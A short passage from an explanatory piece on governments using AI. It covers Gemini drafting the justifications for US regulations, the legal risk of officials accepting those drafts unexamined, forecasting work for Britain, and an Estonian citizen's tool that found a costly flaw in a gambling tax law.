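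Drafting comes closer to advice on what to decide. According to Stokel-Walker, the US government plans to use Google's Gemini to help write the supporting text for changes to regulations. That text has to give the reasons for a rule, so an official who accepts the AI's draft may accept reasons that nobody in the department has thought through. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that a court could strike down a rule if officials used AI to skip the required procedures.

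The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In Estonia, a member of the public built a tool that found a mistake in a gambling tax law, which had let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month. The prime minister has since suggested that parliament use AI to check bills for mistakes. Anyone could confirm the mistake by reading the clause, so legislators could use the finding without trusting the tool's judgement.
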